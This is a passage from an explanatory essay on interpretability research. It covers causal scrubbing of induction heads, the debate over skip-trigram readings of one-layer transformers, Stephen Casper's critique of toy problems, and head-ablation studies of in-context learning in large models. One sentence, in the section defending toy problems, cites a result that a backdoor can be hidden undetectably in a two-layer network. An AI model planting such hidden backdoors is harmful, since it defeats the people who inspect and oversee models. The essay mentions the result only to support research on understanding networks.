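To test the claim about values, the researchers gave the induction heads values that combined the real token's embedding with the first-layer heads' output on an unrelated text. This recovered 90%. Testing the claim about keys recovered 79%, and testing the claim about queries recovered only 51%. Testing all three claims together recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

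The researchers suspected that the first-layer heads were responsible. Many of these heads put much of their attention on the current token. At "D", such a head adds a second, altered copy of "D" to the residual stream, and an induction head can learn to read both copies. In the scrubbed model, the second copy comes from an unrelated token, so the induction head gets contradictory information about which token to match.

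The first refinement therefore let the induction heads use the first-layer heads' typical attention to the current and previous tokens, but not how that attention varies between texts. This raised the combined score to 62%. The researchers then let the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens, which allows for the longer matches Scherlis had seen. This raised the score to 76%.

Three first-layer heads still lowered the score because they attend to every copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, one of them attends to each "Democratic" so far. The copies all have the same embedding, so the head's output is the same as if it attended only to the current token. But its attention on any one text differs greatly from its average over many texts, and the scrubbing had used attention from other texts. When the researchers left these three heads and the previous-token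 head unscrubbed, the score rose to 91%. This didn't satisfy them, because the explanation no longer specified what those four heads do. They then assumed that the three heads act as if they attend only to the current token, and scrubbed the previous-token head again. This more specific explanation scored 86%.

A final refinement dealt with exceptions in the previous-token head's behavior. When "I've" is written with a curly apostrophe, which takes up two tokens, the head at "ve" skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The head also behaves unusually just after "a" or "an", at "to", and at full stops. Putting such cases in a separate class brought the score to 89%.

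| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| With typical first-layer attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| With the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| With four first-layer heads left untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| With three heads treated as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
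| With exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the other three. For the naive hypothesis, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36. Its combined score is therefore low because the errors in three partly correct claims compound, and the claim about queries is by far the worst of the three.

The scores also measure only where the heads get their information. Redwood's diagrams for induction listed the inputs that matter and left each component's computation unchanged, so a head could use the last three tokens for something other than matching and still score 86%. The 35% score can be compatible with Scherlis's 65% because he tested whether a head attends where the rule predicts, while causal scrubbing tested the route by which information reaches the head. A head may follow the simple rule quite closely and still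 get its information by a complicated route.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues tested the same model again at Redwood with a stricter measure. Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so if an explanation makes the model too good at one token and too bad at another, the errors cancel. The new measure takes the absolute difference in loss at each token before averaging. It also covers all of the first 300 tokens of each text, not just those where induction is likely to help.

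By this measure, the simple mechanism explained 28.2% of what the induction heads do. Allowing for first-layer heads that attend to the current token raised this to 48.6%. Most of the gain came from queries and values, while the score for keys rose only from about 53% to 56%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that the keys must also use tokens further back than the previous one, and went on to an explanation with longer matches.

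### What the percentages mean

It isn't obvious whether 35% is a bad score. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, wrote a few months later that his biggest regret about the research was having thought he knew how to interpret its numbers. He no longer knew whether a score like 50% meant an explanation was basically wrong, or mostly right but missing some minor factors. He suggested judging explanations by how useful they are for some further task, such as finding inputs that make a model fail.

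Neel Nanda liked the method but worried that it might set the bar too high for what counts as a real circuit. Some explanations have scored well, though, so the naive induction hypothesis did not do poorly just because the test is impossible to pass. Another researcher wrote a version of the test for small networks that do modular addition and reported that Nanda's explanation of their algorithm held up quite well. Redwood's own explanation of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced scored 72%, though on a scale with a different zero point.

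The method can also score explanations too highly. Redwood Research notes that it cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It may also overrate an explanation that omits a component that works against the behaviour. A score of 86% therefore does not guarantee that only 14% is missing.

In a later review of the work, Shlegeris wrote that the results showed that induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed". This criticism applies more to many readers of the two papers than to the papers themselves. Elhage and colleagues called the pair of heads "the minimal way to create an induction head" and added that real ones can be more complicated. They mentioned other two-layer models with a head that attends further back than the previous token, presumably for longer matches. Redwood's researchers also asked some of Olsson's co-authors to guess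 how much the naive hypothesis would recover, and the guesses were roughly right.

The framework paper was wrong about its own model, though, because of the bug in its composition diagram. In a 2023 exchange with Shlegeris, Chris Olah conceded that his team had misunderstood the model's induction heads. He added that they had chosen the model as the simplest example they could find, not as a typical one. The corrected diagram shows extra composition with a head that attends to the last several tokens, which fits well with the longer matches Redwood found in its own models.

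The two men also disagreed about whether induction heads do much besides induction. Redwood's researchers thought the two induction heads they studied probably did, but they didn't measure it. They had seen a first-layer head attend from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party", and guessed that this helped the induction heads match related words. Shlegeris cited the study as evidence that the heads also do other things, without saying how much.

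Olah replied that the study had mostly improved the description of a single behaviour. He compared this to researchers thinking that a neuron in an image model detects golden retrievers, then finding that it has always responded to floppy ears, which several breeds have. He had looked at many random examples and believed that most induction heads mainly do induction, though he had not checked this rigorously. Shlegeris then agreed that the causal scrubbing results were not really about this question.

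Redwood's researchers recovered most of the loss that the naive hypothesis had missed by allowing for extra copies of the current token and for longer matches, both of which can contribute to induction. The rest could come from other behaviour, or from induction with details that nobody had described yet.

Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after the study. Shlegeris wrote that it stopped partly because causal scrubbing kept showing how incomplete the explanations were. He thought the method had little influence on other researchers, partly because it is a nuisance to implement and partly because it makes their explanations look bad.

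### Are one-layer models lists of skip-trigrams?

The exchange with Olah took place under a forum post in which Shlegeris questioned the framework paper's account of an even simpler model, a transformer with one attention layer. Elhage and colleagues had written that such a model can be understood as a table of which token follows which, plus several sets of skip-trigrams ("A … B C" patterns). They said that anyone could read these off the weights, which left the model in a form "where all parameters are contextualized and understandable".

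Shlegeris, and at least some other readers, had taken this as a mathematical claim that one can rewrite the model as a list of skip-trigrams. He argued that this claim is false because of the softmax. If $s_j$ is the score of the token at position $j$, that token's share of the head's attention is

$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Elhage and colleagues correctly note in a footnote that once a head's attention to a token is fixed, the effect on the output depends only on that token. But as they acknowledge, how much the head attends to that token depends on every token so far, because the softmax denominator sums over all of them.

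If an earlier token has a score of 2 and ten other tokens each have a score of 0, the earlier token gets $7.4/(7.4+10)$, or about 42% of the attention, since $e^2$ is about 7.4 and $e^0$ is 1. If one of the ten scores 4 instead, the earlier token's share drops to $7.4/(7.4+54.6+9)$, or about 10%, because $e^4$ is about 54.6. If full attention to the earlier token would raise the logit of some next word by 3, its contribution falls from about 1.3 to 0.3. The earlier token, the current token and the next word haven't changed, so a table of skip-trigrams would give the same number in both cases.

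Shlegeris also constructed a task that a one-layer model can do and skip-trigrams can't. There are only four possible texts, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the last letter. With skip-trigrams, the first letter contributes some amount $f$ to the preference for T over F, the second letter contributes $g$, and the current letter Q contributes a constant $q$. Getting all four right requires

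$$f(A)+g(C)+q>0,\qquad f(B)+g(D)+q>0$$

$$f(A)+g(D)+q<0,\qquad f(B)+g(C)+q<0$$

The two sums in the first line add up to the same total as the two in the second line. That total would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of numbers works.

A transformer with one layer and two heads can output T for AC and BD, and F for AD and BC. The first head gives B a very large attention score and writes nothing when it attends to B, so it has no effect if the text starts with B. If the text starts with A, the head attends to the second letter and writes T for C and F for D. The second head works the same way with A and B swapped, so it has no effect if the text starts with A, and otherwise writes F for C and T for D. Shlegeris thought a real model could learn this easily.

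A language model might use the same trick to switch off a head in the wrong kind of text. Shlegeris imagined a head that attends to nouns in news articles and suggests related nouns. In Python code these suggestions would make the model's predictions worse, so the head could attend strongly to Python keywords and output nothing. Someone reading the head's table would see the noun patterns but not that they stop working in code. Each entry makes sense only in relation to the other scores and the texts the model actually receives, so Shlegeris concluded that the parameters weren't understandable in the sense the paper had claimed.

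This objection does not affect the framework paper's equations, because they include the actual attention pattern on a given text. With that pattern fixed, each head's contribution is still the linear function the paper describes. The objection applies to the further step of inferring the model's behaviour from two tables without running it. Elhage and colleagues had noted a related difficulty, warning that scores are not comparable between different current tokens and that they knew of no right way to normalise them.

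Olah called the example a valuable contribution. He had always thought of skip-trigrams as competing for a head's attention, but had not realised that the competition could produce this behaviour. He compared the tables to a list of how strongly different proteins bind to a target, which can be accurate even though a protein that binds strongly may block another. He also thought that Shlegeris might have read too much into the phrase "independent skip-trigram models", which was meant to say that the heads are independent of each other. He promised to add a link to the example in the paper, but did not mention it in either of his two entries below the article.

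Nanda agreed that one-layer models do more than apply skip-trigrams, though he wasn't sure how much this matters in practice. He suggested several other things these models could do with a softmax. One pattern could suppress another, an earlier token could count for less the further back it is, and a head could use a few telltale tokens to distinguish code from prose. When Shlegeris raised the same criticisms of Nanda's reading list for newcomers, Nanda agreed to add a caveat. He still recommended the framework paper for its way of thinking about transformers, but accepted that it somewhat overstates how well it explains tiny models.

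Participants in a research programme that Redwood ran had tested the approximation on a real one-layer model, and Shlegeris summarised the fit as fair but not excellent. He did not claim that the approximation is useless, but he had seen no persuasive evidence either way on whether it helps people interpret models. His proof shows what one-layer transformers can do, but gives little evidence of how often trained ones do it.

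He cared more about the general lesson. He doubted that anyone could understand a model without reference to the data it receives, and thought interpretability researchers should accept this instead of trying to get around it. Olah agreed that data is useful, just as it helps to watch an unfamiliar program run. But he wanted to know whether a model would be safe in situations unlike its training, and an explanation that holds only on a narrow set of texts might fail in those situations. In Anthropic's early days, Olah had looked only at arithmetic problems to study how a language model does arithmetic. He soon had an explanation, but it failed when he went back to ordinary text, where the same components were often mainly doing other things.

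A Redwood researcher asked Olah whether studying a real model on such a narrow set of examples was any better than training a toy model on them. Olah said he might prefer the toy model. It would be less clear what the results meant for real models, but he expected them at least to be true of the toy model.

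## Stephen Casper's critique of work on toy problems

Even if Olah is right that toy models give more reliable results, researchers still have to extend those results to real models. Olsson and colleagues tried to do this in the last of their six arguments. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT who studied interpretability and ways of making models fail, argued that safety researchers were learning far less from toy problems than they hoped.

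### From two layers to forty

In the sixth argument, Olsson and colleagues infer from the similar measurements at every size that large models work the way small ones do. They ask where a change between the small and large models would occur, and why their measurements show no sign of it. They also advise caution when extrapolating across many orders of magnitude.

Their appendix does contain some signs that induction heads change in larger models. In the small attention-only models, the induction heads form in the last layer. In the small models with MLPs and five or six layers, more of them form in the second-to-last layer. But in the models with 24 and 40 layers, most are in the first half of the network, and the scores separate them less sharply from other heads. A head in the last layer can only affect the prediction directly. A head in the first half of a 40-layer model writes to a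 residual stream that at least 20 more layers will read, so much of its output may serve as input for other components. Olsson and colleagues guessed something similar about their translation head, which often attended to the right word without making the translation more probable.

Their rival explanation is that other combinations of heads form at the same moment in larger models and account for most in-context learning. This is plausible because larger models have many more possible pairs of heads. A small two-layer model in the paper has 12 heads per layer, so there are 144 pairs in which a first-layer head can feed a second-layer one. The 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers of 40 heads, which allows about 1.25 million such pairs.

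"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no experiment that intervenes on a large model. Anthropic's researchers removed heads only in small models, although removing the induction heads from a large one is the obvious test. The compute needed to remove every head in turn grows as $N^{4/3}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so testing a model a thousand times larger takes ten thousand times as much compute. The models they built with smeared keys also had only one or two layers.

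Omitting MLP layers also weakens the inference, because it could have led Elhage and colleagues to a component that exists only in toy models. But small models with MLP layers formed induction heads too, though researchers could recognise those heads only by their behaviour.

Nanda gave Filan an example of what a theory of attention alone would leave out. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a model has to produce "Paris". Nanda expected attention heads to collect the pieces of the name at the token "Tower", MLP neurons to look up the city there, and later heads to carry the answer to the end of the sentence. Someone who understood every head would know how the name and the answer moved between tokens, but not how the model got from one to the other. In the same interview, Nanda joked that "we hate MLPs and pretend they don't exist" when he explained the framework paper's types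 of composition.

### Casper's case

Casper made his criticisms in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, twelve forum posts from February 2023. The sixth post covers a line of research from the vision work in Distill to causal scrubbing, including both Anthropic papers. He claimed only that at least one of his criticisms applied to each paper. He also thought the papers made fairly compelling cases for the mechanisms they described.

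Casper describes induction heads briefly, comparing their task to a two-state machine that checks an earlier token and either returns the token after it, if it matches, or moves back one place. He writes that Anthropic studied the heads directly in small models but much less directly in large ones, mostly through correlation and analogy, plus some interventions that its own researchers graded as weak evidence. Casper acknowledges that Nanda corrected a mistake about the paper's arguments in an earlier draft of his critique, but doesn't say what the mistake was.

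The published version of Casper's critique is fair, and even a little generous, since the interventions were all on small models. It omits the argument from the known mechanism, which Olsson and colleagues had graded as medium evidence that induction heads make at least some contribution in large models.

Casper's main argument against toy problems goes roughly like this:

1. Safety researchers need interpretability to find faults in AI systems where mistakes could be very serious.
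2. People use neural networks for problems that nobody can solve by writing a program, so the important faults will not have trivial mechanisms.
3. Mechanistic interpretability has so far explained networks, or parts of networks, whose task has a simple solution that a person can guess.
4. Its successes are therefore poor evidence that it will find the faults that matter.

The second step is doubtful because a network can solve a problem that nobody could program and still have parts that do simple things. For example, nobody can write a program that predicts text as well as a 13-billion-parameter model, but that model contains heads whose basic rule can be stated in a sentence. Some dangerous faults might also depend on a simple part. The argument is much stronger against hopes of explaining a whole model this way.

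Casper also wanted to know how researchers had chosen their tasks. If they try many and publish the one that works out neatly, the result looks more general than it is. This concern applies more to studies that begin with a chosen task than to induction heads, which Anthropic's researchers found in models trained on ordinary text. But induction heads were subject to a different kind of selection. Nanda told Filan that they are easy to notice, because their attention forms a diagonal stripe on repeated text, and that models devote a lot of resources to induction because it is so useful for prediction. A mechanism that researchers find because it is conspicuous may well be tidier than most.

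Casper objects to hand-picked examples for a similar reason. A network has so many neurons and weights that a determined researcher will find some that seem to fit together sensibly. Such examples show how well a method does at its best, and a field that rewards them will get methods that are good in the best case and perhaps poor on average. Casper took his examples from the vision papers. In the induction-heads paper, the objection applies to the fourth argument, which presents three of a model's 1,600 heads. Even these three vary a lot in how well they fit the definition, since the translation head scored only 0.20 for copying and the literal copying head scored 0.89. But Olsson and colleagues called the examples anecdotal, and their other arguments don't depend on them.

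### Who will think of the mechanism?

Casper's argument about scale is more original. *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (Casper, 2023) divides mechanistic interpretability into proposing a mechanism and then testing whether the network really uses it. Casper was optimistic about testing and thought causal scrubbing was a promising way to do it.

Proposing a mechanism is harder, because it amounts to writing a program. Working from a description of the task is program synthesis, working from examples of inputs and outputs is program induction, and working from the weights resembles translation between programming languages. Computer scientists have studied all three for a long time and still can't do them well on large problems. Even translation between Python and Java, which are both readable languages, was only partly automatic. In the circuits papers, a person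 thought of the program, which works only when the program is simple. Casper concluded that automating this step was the only kind of mechanistic interpretability the safety community should prioritise.

Induction heads show a way to avoid part of this problem. Once somebody had worked out the mechanism in a two-layer model, software could score the heads of any other model for the same behaviour, with hardly any more human effort for larger models. Nanda made a heat map of induction heads in 40 open-source models, which would have been impractical if each model had needed its own theory. But this kind of search finds only what somebody has already thought of, and if the rival explanation is right, it would miss the other combinations of heads.

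One reader of Casper's sixth post thought full automation was too strict a requirement. The reader argued that human ideas are useful, and that human work should grow much more slowly than the network. The search for induction heads does well by that standard. The original discovery provides very little evidence, since nobody has had to repeat it for a mechanism that exists only in a large model.

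When he interviewed Casper, Filan also objected that interpretability should be easier than program synthesis, because the researcher has the task, the examples and the weights all at once. Casper said that having all three would help in practice, but that he knew of no proof that it removes the underlying difficulty. Filan also mentioned type checkers, which establish something useful about a piece of code without working out everything it does. Casper liked this idea, though he knew of few examples of it for trained networks.

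### Usefulness and isolation

Casper saw interpretability mainly as a way to find and fix faults, so he thought its methods should be judged against every other way of doing that. He thought the circuits papers had shown little engineering value, and he wanted benchmarks. In his view, a good explanation should let people predict how a model will handle new kinds of input, edit the model to change its behaviour, or replace it with a simpler program.

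Research on induction heads had made some progress on each of these, through the predictions about random tokens, the ablations and Scherlis's written rule. The researchers did not compare their results with what a method requiring less effort could have achieved, an omission central to Casper's complaint.

Casper accepted that engineers benefit from basic science, and he did not want everyone to stop exploring. He told Filan that he was pulling towards a middle position because most interpretability research in AI safety was about understanding. He thought more people should be working on applications if dangerous systems might arrive soon. Applications also give researchers a clearer signal of whether they are making progress.

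Casper's criticism that the field was isolated has less to do with the two papers. He described a small community, held together by friendships and the Alignment Forum, whose members often advised newcomers to start projects without reading much. He expected this to lead people to rename and repeat existing research, and NLP academics made a similar complaint later that year. His main example was superposition, a network's way of storing more features than it has neurons, which he considered close to an older academic literature on "entanglement", and he did not accuse anyone of reinventing the induction head.

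In a better-documented case, a reader commented under Casper's fifth post that causal scrubbing resembled research on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. Redwood's researchers replied that they had known that research well and thought theirs was importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it.

### The defence of toy problems

Another commenter on the fifth post replied that science is full of toy problems that led to theories about real ones, and that understanding small mechanisms can prove useful in ways nobody predicts. Casper agreed about science but thought toy problems in this field were easier in an important way, because a person could supply the program. He compared such work to having people write simple search algorithms by hand and calling that research on program synthesis. He also thought toy work should eventually lead to competitive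 engineering, and saw no clear trend towards it after six years of circuits research.

The commenter's point is true but very general, since some toy problems have not led to scientific progress. Induction heads would have been a better example. Anthropic's researchers studied a toy model, found a component that nobody had described in those terms, and then found it in much larger models. The defenders had this kind of result in mind, but it is a scientific result, and Casper was asking for tools.

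Filan suggested that researchers might start with toy models to learn which kinds of structure make a network understandable. He mentioned a result that someone can hide a backdoor in a two-layer network so well that finding it is as hard as solving a difficult graph problem, even with access to all the weights. If arbitrary networks can be that opaque, it makes sense to build ones that aren't. Casper was enthusiastic about designing more readable networks and thought safety researchers were neglecting this work.

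Casper also published two trained networks and challenged people to recover the rule he had used to label each network's training data. One was a small image classifier, and the other was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories. The networks were still toys, but the people trying to explain them hadn't chosen the tasks.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn began work on both challenges at a weekend hackathon. They recovered the rule for the image classifier and, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), supported their explanation with interventions and causal scrubbing. For the transformer, they worked out how the network assigned its labels but not the rule behind them. In their post on the second challenge, they argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule because the network had not learned it. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic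 Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Casper accepted both solutions, the second with some reservations.

This result is good evidence against the suspicion that the methods work only on tasks their users have picked. It doesn't answer the argument about scale, because the two networks were tiny and two experts did the reasoning. Guessing a mechanism from the task is also risky. Someone who knew Casper's rule might have looked for it in the transformer's weights, but it wasn't there.

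### A circuit can be common and explain little

When Filan asked how far results from small models carry over to larger ones, Nanda said he was confused about this too and that there was not much data. His main evidence was that induction heads had appeared "in every transformer we've looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters". One-layer models are the exception, as the theory predicts. Filan noted that GPT-3 was more than ten times larger. Nanda replied that parameter count was a somewhat overrated guide to ability, since DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, was about as good as a Google model several times its size.

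This is good evidence that the circuit, or at least its behaviour, recurs in large models, but it reveals very little about how much of a large model's behaviour the circuit explains. Previous-token heads also appear in many language models, and nobody concludes from this that they explain most of what those models do. A component can be present in every model and still explain a smaller share of behaviour in each larger one. Looking at his heat map during the interview, Nanda thought the fraction of heads doing induction fell slightly as models grew, though he did not trust his visual estimate.

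The sixth argument needs both claims, but its evidence is much better for the claim about recurrence. Nanda told Filan that the argument was "kind of cheating", because it only restates the other five and adds that they obviously generalise. He thought it was correct but should not be numbered separately. He also thought the smeared keys strongly supported the importance of the circuit, but did not prove that large models use it in the same way or that all their induction heads depend on it.

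His best reason for expecting the mechanism to matter in large models was efficiency. To use earlier text, a model has to find the parts that are relevant now. It could store a table of which features are relevant to which others, but for a thousand features that table may need a million entries. It could instead map related things to the same direction in the residual stream and look for matches, which takes about a thousand entries. Induction heads already look for matches, and fuzzy ones can match on meaning. This is a good argument that large models should do something like induction, but finding out how much of their in-context learning works this way requires measuring large models directly.

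Critics could also confuse how simple a mechanism is with how much it explains. The forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* grants that researchers may be on the way to reverse engineering "the mechanism of regex in LLMs", and adds "Cool." (A regex, or regular expression, is a pattern used to search text.) The post admits that this part rests on feeling rather than argument. The comparison to regex is a reasonable description of strict induction, but a simple mechanism can have a large effect, as induction does in the small models.

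### How the argument looked by 2025

By 2025 nobody had much reason to doubt that induction heads occur in large models, and Anthropic's researchers later found them throughout Claude Haiku 3.5. The debate had shifted to how people could use this kind of knowledge, and Casper's opponents had moved somewhat closer to his view on that question.

Nanda, by then head of interpretability at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in July 2025 that he had given up hoping to reverse engineer models completely. He now saw the field as one useful tool among many. He had once thought it had a low chance of being an enormous deal, and now thought it had a high chance of being a "medium big deal". He also reported that probes, which the framework paper had deliberately avoided, had beaten more elaborate techniques. Casper had asked for this sort of comparison.

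In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda advised researchers to follow their curiosity for a limited time. His own team aims for two weeks, and then looks for an objective task to test whether what they found is true and useful. If their finding fails the test, they change their approach or move to another problem. Casper had wanted much the same thing in 2023, though Nanda leaves room for curiosity at the start.

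Casper and Nanda were among the many co-authors of Sharkey and colleagues' long research agenda, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025. It includes Casper's concern, the automation of interpretability research, among the field's open problems, but does not adopt his stronger view that automation was the only thing worth prioritising.

The benchmarks Casper called for have also appeared. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) had research groups compare their methods for locating circuits on a common set of tests. The underlying benchmark has four tasks, two chosen because researchers had already studied them heavily and two because they hadn't. This makes it harder to pick a task that happens to suit a method. The benchmark measures how well methods find circuits, but an engineer might want to know whether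 finding the circuit helps to fix anything.

Others still defended the goal of understanding models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the induction-heads paper, argued that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track, and that better interpretability could help developers set limits on a model's possible errors. Christopher Potts of Stanford, whose research on causal abstraction had been discussed in the comments on Casper's post, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that doubting theories in general is a bad long-term bet, because deep causal theories lead to new techniques. But he also wanted researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems that show off a method.

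*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later forum post, criticises the new emphasis on usefulness. It discusses tools that answer questions about a model's activations without explaining its mechanism. These tools may be useful, but "usefulness is not the same as understanding", and the post asks researchers to be honest about which of the two they are trying to improve. Casper's tests would not always distinguish usefulness from understanding, since a tool can predict a model's behaviour well on every input tested without giving any reason to trust its predictions on other inputs.

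## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning in large models

Several groups tested the central hypothesis of the induction-heads paper on large models and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning. Seven months later, Yin and Steinhardt concluded that few-shot learning in larger models hardly depends on them. Both groups ran careful experiments, and much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what they measured and which heads they removed.

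### Two things called in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues knew that "in-context learning" had two meanings. They called few-shot learning a "micro" perspective, since it concerns specific tasks, and falling loss a "macro" one. They chose falling loss because it does not depend on which tasks a researcher picks, and they expected the two to correlate on average.

A model can get a good in-context learning score and still fail a few-shot task. For example, a model that could only copy from earlier text would quickly pick up the names and stock phrases in a long news story. Its loss would be much lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, which would give it a good score. But it would fail on the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", because the answer, "late", appears nowhere in the prompt. A literal induction head at the last colon would attend to the words after the earlier colons,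 "cold" and "short", and make those more likely.

A model can also do well at few-shot learning without improving its score. Ten pairs of antonyms take up about 40 tokens, counting punctuation, so a model that works out the task from them does so before the 50th token, where the score begins.

Most NLP researchers used "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, so many readers thought the paper claimed that induction heads explain how GPT-3 learns a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues did hope to explain this too, and they presented heads that performed translation and pattern matching to make it plausible. But they measured in-context learning by how much a model's loss fell for tokens later in the context.

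Olsson and colleagues also listed two results from other groups that seemed to conflict with their hypothesis. One was O'Connor and Andreas's finding that deleting every word except the nouns from the earlier text could improve a model's predictions. An induction head relies on which word followed which, so deleting most of the words should make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues replied that the improvement appeared only when the researchers retrained the model on the altered text, and that the differences were small enough to be variation between training runs. Without retraining, the results fitted the hypothesis, as did another experiment in the same study, which found that word order matters.

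The other result came from Xie and colleagues, who trained models on artificial text designed around one theory of in-context learning. LSTMs, an older type of network with no attention heads, did better on this text than transformers. Olsson and colleagues suspected that the artificial text suited LSTMs, and pointed out that transformers are better at using context in natural text. This is a reasonable reply, but it still means that a network can learn from context without induction heads if the text has the right structure. Nobody had shown how much of large models' in-context learning is of this kind.

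### A model with 66 billion parameters

The first test on a very large model came nine months after the paper. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied OPT-66B, Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3. OPT-66B is about five times the size of Anthropic's largest model in the original study. They tested in-context learning in the few-shot sense, measuring accuracy on 14 standard language tasks, such as commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension, with zero, one or five examples in the prompt.

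Removing each of OPT-66B's 4,608 attention heads separately on every task would have taken too much compute, so the researchers estimated each head's importance from gradients. The estimate is large if a small change in the head's output would change the loss a lot, and one pass through the data gives estimates for every head. The researchers then removed heads a tenth of the total at a time, starting with the least important.

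Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were removed. The model could lose only about 20% of its MLP layers before accuracy began to fall sharply when the prompt had no examples, and only about 10% when it had one or five.

Bansal and colleagues also scored every head for prefix matching and copying on random tokens. Few heads scored well on prefix matching, and nearly all of those were in the upper half of the model. Many more scored well on copying. To see whether the important heads were induction heads, they added up all the heads' prefix-matching scores and tracked how much of the total remained as they pruned heads. Most of it remained after they removed the least important 20% of heads, and it began to drop steeply only after 40%. Prefix matching was also somewhat more concentrated in the heads that mattered when the prompt included examples than in those that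 mattered when it didn't. They concluded that induction heads can do more sophisticated things than copying, but that some other heads can too.

This is only correlational evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something, because nobody removed only the induction heads. The two pruning curves also offer weak evidence against the stronger claim. Between 40% and 70% pruning, the model quickly lost prefix matching while its accuracy stayed about the same. The comparison is rough, because the accuracy curves used a separate ranking of heads for each task, and the lost prefix matching may have come from many heads that each did only a little of it.

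A head can also matter to a task without contributing to learning from examples. The ranking of heads with five examples correlated at 0.41 with the ranking for one example and at 0.37 with the ranking for none. The gap between these correlations would probably be bigger if a separate set of heads did the learning from examples.

### Removing the induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova did the more direct experiment, using Meta's Llama-3-8B and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM2-20B. They scored all the heads for prefix matching on random tokens and removed the top 1% or 3%, about 10 or 31 heads in Llama. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

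They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over other text, here 500 long samples of ordinary English. This avoids the objection Redwood's researchers had made to setting a head's output to zero.

Researchers made up tasks that a model was very unlikely to have learned in training. In one, the model has to label a four-letter string "Foo" if it repeats a pair of letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The examples never paired the query's fruit with another animal, so a head could not solve the task by matching the exact word.

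The table gives accuracy in percent. The prompts contained ten examples for the two-label tasks, where guessing would score 50%, and twenty for the four-label task, where guessing would score 25%.

| Task | Model | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
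| Repeated letters | InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, two labels | Llama-3-8B | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, two labels | InternLM2-20B | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels | Llama-3-8B | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Word pairs, four labels | InternLM2-20B | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

The induction heads matter much more than random ones. Ten heads out of about a thousand account for most of Llama's ability to recognize repeated letters. Removing heads usually had a smaller effect on the larger model, which still scored 89.1% on the two-label word pairs without 3% of its heads.

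Crosbie and Shutova then measured how much models gain on ordinary NLP tasks from ten examples compared with none. In Llama, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this gain by 63.8% on a task of identifying subjective sentences, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task, the removal made the model do slightly worse with examples than without. Hate-speech detection was an exception in Llama, with no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones. On nearly all the tasks, removing induction heads hurt performance with examples more than performance without them, so the heads did more than support the model's general performance.

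Their last experiment kept the heads but blocked some of the heads' attention. In the word-pair tasks, a token could no longer attend to tokens that had followed others of its kind. For example, a fruit could not attend to the animals that came after earlier fruits, and a colon could not attend to the labels that came after earlier colons. In Llama, this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads in most of the tasks. In InternLM, it usually did more. Blocking the top 3% of heads reduced accuracy on repeated letters to 61.2%, while removing them reduced it to 72.5%. This is possibly because a blocked head still writes to the residual stream based on the wrong tokens, while the average that replaces a removed head's output is at least harmless.

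This result shows that the heads need to attend to those positions, and Crosbie and Shutova took it as evidence that the heads work by induction. But any head that learns a task from examples has to attend to the labels, so blocking attention from the colon to the labels would disable it whether or not it works by matching and copying. They acknowledge that they did not test for other mechanisms and that no experiment of this kind could rule them out.

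### Function-vector heads

By then there was a rival mechanism, based on work in 2023 and 2024 by two groups who found that a model's representation of a task can be extracted from a prompt as a single vector, called a function vector. For example, researchers can average the outputs of certain attention heads in a model that has just read several pairs of antonyms, then add the result to the residual stream while the model reads a prompt with no antonyms in it. The model then tends to give the opposite of the prompt's last word. The heads that supply the vector are called function-vector heads.

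Yin and Steinhardt explain how to find them:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and record each head's average output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from the first step.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

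In symbols, a head $a$ has the score

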